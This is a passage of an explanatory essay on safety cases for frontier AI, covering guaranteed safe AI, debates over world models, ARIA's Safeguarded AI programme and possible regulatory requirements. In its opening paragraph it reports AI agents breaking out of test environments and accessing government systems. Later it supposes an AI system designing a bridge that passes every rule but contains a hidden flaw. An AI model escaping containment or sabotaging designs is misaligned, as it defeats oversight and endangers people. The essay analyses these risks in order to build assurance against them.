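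The incidents also show that the template's inability argument no longer fits the strongest models. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. For a model that can hack, Goemans and colleagues list two other kinds of argument. A control argument holds that safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model wouldn't cause the harm even though it could. Both depend more on premises that a machine can't check, because the developer can no longer rely on a measured low score and has to predict how a capable model will behave when it meets a safeguard nobody has tried on it before.

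### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than test results can give. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper, and a co-author summarizes it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach puts three components between a powerful AI system and the world:

- A world model describes what would happen as a result of each output of the AI system.
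- A safety specification states what must or must not happen.
- A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the output meets the specification.

In K, S ⊢ R, the world model serves as K, the AI system's output as S, and the safety specification as R.

No world model can be exact, and the proposal does not require it to be. The model only has to be a "sound overapproximation", which means that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is vague, but it is true if the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. The whole guarantee is then a chain:

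```
what can really happen  ⊆  what the world model allows  ⊆  what the specification permits
```

The verifier proves the second link, but no verifier can prove the first, because it is about the real world. Loosening the world model makes the first link easier to satisfy but the second harder to prove. For example, a world model that allowed any temperature would never be wrong about temperature, but it couldn't be used to prove that a reactor won't overheat.

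The guarantee can also be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that part of a system exceeds 15 degrees. A runtime monitor adds protection by switching to a simpler, trusted controller when real measurements contradict the world model. Instead of verifying behavior years ahead, the verifier can then check that for the next few moments the trusted controller could still take over and return the system to safety.

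### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a sceptic, Andrew Dickson, who writes that any proofs will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers formally verified properties of the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

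Dickson's hardest example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. Such a proof would seem to require predicting what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body to start the simulation. Even with a proof, a buyer would have to check that the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

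Steve Omohundro, who has advocated provably safe systems together with Max Tegmark, replies that nobody needs to simulate a body. A DNA synthesizer could be built to make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved authority. Engineers would then have to prove only that this restriction works, including that the machine deletes its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it.

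This answers the objection about simulation well and makes the proof far more practical. It also moves the biological judgment to the authority, which still has to decide which sequences are safe. Its signature plays the same role as Rushby's "good_doc". If the authority approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

Omohundro also uses bridges as an example. Engineers have no complete model of the world, but they have design rules, and bridges that follow the rules usually stand for a very long time. If someone writes the rules in Lean, an AI system can design a bridge and supply a proof that it follows them, which anyone can check without trusting the designer. But those rules have worked for engineers who wanted their bridges to stand. An AI system trying to make a bridge fall could search for a design that follows every rule and has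 a flaw the rules don't cover. The proof would still be useful against honest mistakes.

Omohundro sees attackers as the main reason to want proofs. Testing works well when future use resembles the tests, but an attacker looks for the rare input that nobody tested. A proof can cover every attack of a specified kind, which no set of tests can do. This argument is strongest for software and cryptographic hardware, where engineers can specify the attacker's abilities precisely. It is weaker for attacks that exploit something outside the model, such as an employee willing to help the attacker.

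Dickson and Omohundro also disagreed in 2024 about how much AI would help. Omohundro expected AI systems to be proving theorems at PhD level by about 2026. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude that November goes well beyond this. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with building world models and measuring the world. Progress in mathematics doesn't settle that part of the dispute.

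Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the advocates of guaranteed safe AI haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time studying the threats directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can inspect them. That is a fair reply as long as people do inspect them, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. The approach may also need many more assumptions than a narrower safety case would.

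### Where the British programme stands

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme had planned to invest in specialized AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. General-purpose AI improved faster than expected, so in November 2025 the programme decided to focus on the tools themselves so that the next generation of AI could use them (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

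Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, she writes that the first version aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme still aims to build a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, but it is moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA reviews proposals quarterly and expects to fund a few projects.

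Those first fields are a sensible choice, and they fit Dickson's objection quite well. Programs and circuits are the parts of the world that engineers can already describe most exactly. Success there would be valuable, especially now that AI systems can find vulnerabilities quickly, but it would be little evidence that anyone can write a world model for a hospital or an election.

In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, was cautious about formal approaches. It noted that most frontier developers did not use formal proofs and that it was unclear whether proofs could scale to frontier models. It was also unsure how structured a safety case for AI should be, but it expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the structure. It still planned to work with researchers on guaranteed safe AI. AI systems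 can now do far more of the proving than they could in 2024, so the doubt about scale is weaker for software, but the point about experiments applies as much as before.

Feakins and colleagues worry more about the timing of safety cases than about their logic. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to justify a model when it is released, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because engineers worked to reduce the chance of harm throughout its design, and testing is only one step. For AI, this would include deciding what data to train on and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

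This criticism applies to formalized arguments too. The five lines about hacking include no information about how the developer trained the model, and even a perfect proof of line 5 would not add any. A proof assistant would at least make updates easier, because it can find every conclusion that relied on the old test scores once somebody removes the premise about them.

### What a regulator could ask for

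Developers' policies mention safety cases, but in loose terms. According to AISI in 2024, Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and one level of DeepMind's framework called for a "safety case with red team validation", where red team validation means having people try to break the safety measures. Neither phrase requires an argument in formal logic.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A framework describes what a company intends to do, so a developer can publish one without arguing that any particular model is safe. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release among the gaps in the current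 rules. Requiring developers to submit a machine-checked argument would go well beyond filling those gaps.

A regulator could get much of the benefit without demanding a full formal proof. It could ask each developer for:

- a list, in plain language, of every premise that the safety claim depends on, with the name of a person who vouches for each one
- an exact description of what the developer tested and what it will deploy, including tools, memory and access rights
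- the reason why each piece of evidence supports its claim, written as a sentence that someone could deny
- the conditions under which the safety case expires, such as a new version of the model or a wider group of users
- live checks on the premises that a machine can measure, such as the isolation of a test environment

The first three items would have exposed most of the gaps that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's argument. The regulator could also ask for a solver-checkable version of any part with many interlocking steps, and a test that the premises don't contradict one another. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into rigid rules, because their purpose is to let developers make an argument that fits their own system. The list is compatible with that purpose because it lets developers choose their argument.

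Someone would still have to read the answers. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review, and developers under commercial pressure will want a faster one. Much of that time went into reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the deployed system. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Some of that information may be too sensitive to publish, so they suggest that developers state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.
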